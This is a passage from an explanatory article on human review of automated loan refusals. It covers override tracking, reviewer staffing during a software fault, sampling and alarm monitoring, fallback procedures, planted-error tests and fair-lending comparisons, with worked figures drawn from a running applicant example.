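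The new guidance doesn't mention overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. In that earlier guidance, the OCC had told managers to review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides". The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it wouldn't cover an agent that read Ruth's payslips. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

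Lighter guidance makes sense for a small bank with one simple scorecard, which could otherwise spend more on documenting the model than on improving it. But American lenders now have less official guidance on checking whether their overrides work. Under the FDIC's manual, examiners still check that managers review override reports and that the bank tracks how the loans perform.

Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, a bank that automates credit decisions should have procedures for overriding the model and for passing problems to more senior staff, as part of its ordinary decision-making. It should also test the quality of the model's output regularly. The guidelines don't specify how many reviewers a bank needs.

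### From repeated mistakes to a repair

The lender should record the cause of each reversal with a code. Six codes would cover most cases: wrong data on the application, an error in a credit report, a relevant fact the form didn't ask for, a rule that doesn't suit the case, a software fault, and a different judgment of the same facts. Labels such as "other" or "miscellaneous" make repeated faults hard to spot, and the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for examiners, treats their frequent use as a sign of broad discretion that staff might use to discriminate.

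Suppose reviewers reverse 25 refusals in March, nine of them for applicants with one payslip showing unusually low pay. The lender's procedure requires staff to report any cause of five or more reversals in a month to the person responsible for that part of the system, who has two weeks to fix it or explain in writing why not. That person could change the 15% rule to use average pay over three months. The lender should then search its old refusals for people who failed the rule because of a single payslip, and invite them to send more payslips.

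This works only if somebody is responsible for the rule. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), another examiners' handbook, includes a checklist for determining whether each model has an owner accountable for its use and performance, and whether serious problems reach senior managers and the board. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies similarly describe "effective challenge" as criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

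However, their definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and the 15% limit could well be one of these. A lender that appointed owners only for models as the guidance defines them might carefully maintain the score that Ruth passed but have nobody in charge of the rule that led to her refusal. Lenders should appoint owners for their policy rules too.

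### How many reviewers the lender needs

Ruth's lender receives 200,000 applications a year and refuses 30% of them. If 5% of the refused applicants appeal and each review takes 45 minutes, the reviews take 2,250 hours a year. A full-time reviewer has about 1,400 hours a year for cases after holidays, training and meetings, so the lender needs 1.6 reviewers and employs two.

Now suppose a software fault raises the share of refusals to 45%. More of the refused applicants are sure the lender has made a mistake, and 15% of them appeal.

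| | Normal conditions | During the fault, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Refusals | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Appeals | 3,000 | 13,500 |
| Hours of review | 2,250 | 10,125 |
| Reviewers needed | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Refusals rise by half, but appeals rise to four and a half times their usual number. About 1,125 appeals arrive each month, and two reviewers can decide only 311, so the backlog grows by about 800 cases a month. Anyone who appeals more than 12 days after the fault begins will wait longer than the GDPR's normal time limit of one month.

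The backlog also lasts much longer than the fault. After three months it contains about 2,440 cases. If the lender then repairs the software and appeals fall back to 250 a month, the two reviewers can clear only 61 old cases a month on top of the new ones, so they would need more than three years to clear the backlog.

The OCC advises banks with automated approvals to have enough resources for the volumes they expect, but appeals are most useful when something unexpected happens. Keeping eight reviewers all year for such events would be wasteful. A cheaper solution is a reserve of five or six employees in other jobs, perhaps former analysts, who each review a few cases a month. The regular work keeps their skills up and gives the security team a reason to leave their access in place.

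Even a good reserve of reviewers shouldn't read every file in a surge. The fault adds about 2,500 refusals a month, and most of those applicants won't appeal. The reviewers should read the first few dozen appeals quickly, look for a shared cause and report it to the system's owner. Once the fault is fixed, the lender can rerun all the affected applications, including those from people who never complained. The reviewers can then concentrate on the applications that are still refused.

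### Checking refusals nobody contests

In a normal year, 57,000 of the lender's 60,000 refused applicants don't appeal. To estimate how many of those refusals are wrong, the reviewers could reassess a random sample of 600 a year, 50 each month, without seeing the original decision. This would take 450 hours a year. If they found 30 mistakes, the lender could estimate that about 5% of its uncontested refusals were wrong, or about 2,850 a year, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

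Small faults are harder to catch. If a fault affected one refusal in 200, a year's sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, but a single month's sample would have only a 22% chance. The reviewer would still have to notice it. The lender should therefore add a second sample, targeted at applications where faults are most likely, such as those affected by a recently changed rule or sent by a new dealer. It should keep the two samples separate, because the targeted one can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

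The reviewers should also contact some of the applicants in the sample and check the main figures with them, because reading files isn't enough to catch a mistake like the one in Ruth's file. A five-minute phone call would have revealed the unpaid leave.

A second look can't prove that a refused applicant would have repaid. Developers of scoring models usually handle this with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the data. According to the FDIC, a typical development sample includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants. The estimates depend on assumptions, and if the lender bases these on people it approved, it may repeat the model's mistakes.

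The alternative is to lend to people the bank would otherwise refuse. The FDIC's manual describes this as too expensive and possibly harmful if the only purpose is to improve a model. That objection is weaker against a small trial just below the cut-off, like the one suggested earlier. According to the OCC, well-run banks cap their trials of new products, for example at 5% of new loans, and a lender could cap this trial much lower.

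### Stopping the model

Someone at the lender must be able to stop the model without first convincing the people who profit from its approvals. The OCC's checklist covers whether control staff have the authority to restrict a model's use. At a car lender, these staff also need to be reachable on Saturdays, when dealers are busy.

By tracking the number of refusals, the lender would detect a fault like the one in the staffing example long before it could from appeals. The lender normally refuses about 240 of its 800 applications per working day. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 26, though real days vary somewhat more because some dealers send weaker applicants than others. During the fault, the lender refuses about 360 people a day, so an alarm set at 280 would go off on the first afternoon.

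The alarm doesn't show whether the software has broken or the applicants have changed. Staff can hold all automatic refusals for a day, let approvals continue, and read 20 of the held files. If the files are sound, they release the refusals, and the delay has done little harm. If approvals have jumped instead, they should hold the approvals.

A fault can also leave the totals unchanged if it refuses good applicants and approves an equal number of bad ones. Lenders therefore also watch how their applicants' scores spread out. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band of scores now (*aᵢ*) with the share when the model was built (*eᵢ*):

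PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Suppose the share of applicants with low scores rises from 20% to 30%, the share with high scores falls from 30% to 20%, and the share with medium scores stays at 50%. The index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change, but a manager who saw a 50% increase in the share of low scores might reasonably disagree.

### A fallback that staff have practised

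If the lender stops the model completely, it will still receive 800 applications a day. Deciding them by hand at half an hour each would take 400 hours, and two reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on cases would decide only 24 of them.

A realistic fallback therefore uses software too. The lender could return to the previous version of its model, or to a simple scorecard with a strict cut-off, and automatically approve only the clearest cases. Reviewers would handle the most urgent of the remaining applications, and the lender would tell the other applicants to expect a delay. A few days of delays would be better than sending thousands of people wrong answers.

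The fallback must not depend on the thing that failed. During the Equifax fault of 2022, an older model that used Equifax scores would have received the same wrong scores as the new one. A lender needs an arrangement with a second bureau and staff who know how to order a report from it.

Twice a year, the reviewers should spend a day deciding copies of 24 recent applications with the main system switched off, using only the fallback's guidelines. The lender can then compare their decisions with the original ones and investigate any differences. The exercise may also uncover practical problems, such as an expired password or guidelines that refer to a screen that no longer exists.

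### Measures that reveal a failing review

Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. The lender should report the longest waits as well as the average, because some applicants may have waited three months even if the average is ten days. It should also compare the time reviewers spend on reversals with the time they spend on confirmations. If a reversal takes 45 minutes and a confirmation takes one minute, the reviewers probably aren't reading most of the files.

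The share of refusals a reviewer reverses is weak evidence of how well they review, since a careless reviewer can have the same rate as a good one. The rate is more useful when the lender assigns cases at random. If two reviewers each decide 1,500 appeals this way, and one reverses 10% while the other reverses 2%, neither luck nor the mix of cases can plausibly explain the gap. A third person should then decide some of both reviewers' cases again to find out which reviewer is wrong.

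Repayment on overridden loans matters most to the lender's accounts, but the lender might wait three years for the results. It should compare these loans with loans to people who only just passed the cut-off, because borrowers with excellent scores will nearly always do better. Even then, the numbers may be too small to settle much. If the reviewers approve 300 loans a year and 5% of such borrowers normally default, the lender should expect 15 defaults, but anything from eight to 22 could be chance.

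A lender can find out faster whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. It copies old applications, changes a figure or removes a page in some of them, and adds them to the reviewers' work without marking them. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The test needs a fair number of files. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has caught 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The lender must also include refusals that were correct, or a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. Staff should know about the tests, and nobody should send a real person a decision on a planted file.

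The lender should also check whether its reviewers treat similar people differently. The OCC's fair lending handbook describes a method that starts from low-side overrides. Suppose a reviewer approved a white applicant with a score of 612 because he had worked for the same employer for 15 years. An examiner looks for refused Black applicants who scored 612 or higher and had been with their employers just as long. If the examiner finds any, the lender has to explain why they didn't get an override too. For high-side overrides, the examiner makes the comparison in the other direction.

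The same handbook covers help that staff give before the software runs. Examiners compare 50 applicants from a protected group who fell just below the cut-off with 50 others who narrowly passed. They check whether staff described both groups' finances in the same way and gave them the same help. A finance agent who asks some buyers about a low payslip, but not others, could create a difference that nobody would find in the overrides. Examiners also check whether managers respond consistently when applicants ask them to reconsider a refusal.

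The OCC removed references to disparate impact from the handbook in July 2025, but these comparisons remain because they concern disparate treatment, meaning that staff treat similar applicants differently. They are harder to make for car loans than for mortgages, since American lenders generally can't ask car buyers about their race and have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses.

Black and colleagues heard in interviews that lenders already rate their models by risk when deciding how thoroughly to test them for discrimination. One participant said the risk is higher the closer a model is to the consumer. By that reasoning, lenders should test the people who override a model at least as thoroughly as the model itself.

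### Would a narrower review be enough?

The appeals, the random sample and 100 planted files would take 2,775 hours a year, and two reviewers have 2,800. They would fall behind the first time one of them fell ill, so the lender needs a third reviewer. At $40 an hour for 2,080 paid hours each, three reviewers cost about $250,000 a year, or $1.25 per application.

If one appeal in ten succeeds, as in the earlier example, the lender makes 300 extra loans. If 270 borrowers repay, earning the lender $2,000 each, and 30 default, costing it $3,000 each, the lender gains $450,000 before paying the reviewers. It would break even at about 166 successful appeals. A car lender can therefore probably afford the full arrangement, even without counting any benefit from finding faults earlier. A lender that earns $20 on each online purchase can't, because 300 extra loans would bring in only $6,000.

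A narrower scheme would cost less. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the amount of human involvement to the risk of the decision, partly because review causes delays. People would take part in decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, and would only monitor the system where the risk is low. This is a reasonable way to divide staff time, but the amount at stake doesn't show which decisions are wrong. A lender in the European Union must also offer a review of small consumer loans as well as large ones.

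A more common scheme is to review only borderline cases. Some banks have what the FDIC calls cut-off bands, ranges of scores that lead to further review by a person. The main advantage of this scheme is that it helps applicants who would never appeal. But it would have missed Ruth, whose score was 65 points above the cut-off.

Reviewing borderline refusals doesn't necessarily take less time than reviewing appeals, either. If a tenth of the lender's 60,000 refusals fell within the borderline band, reviewing them at 45 minutes each would take 4,500 hours, twice as long as the appeals. Unless the reviewers contacted the applicants, they would also be weighing the same facts as the model, which is when overrides tend to do harm. A borderline score only means that the model rates the applicant close to the lender's limit, and isn't evidence that the data is wrong or that a person knows something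 more.

A lender would do better to refer cases in which the data looks doubtful. American payslips usually show the total paid so far that year. If Ruth applied at the start of July, hers would show $21,450, or $3,575 a month. If the application form had required that total, the software could have compared it with the $1,950, detected the mismatch and sent her file to a person before refusing her.

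For very small loans, the lender could let applicants correct a figure online and rerun the application at once, then offer a short human review to anyone it still refuses. Under this process, Ruth would have been approved in minutes. In Europe, the lender would have to offer human review from the start to anyone who asked, but many applicants would probably choose the faster online correction.
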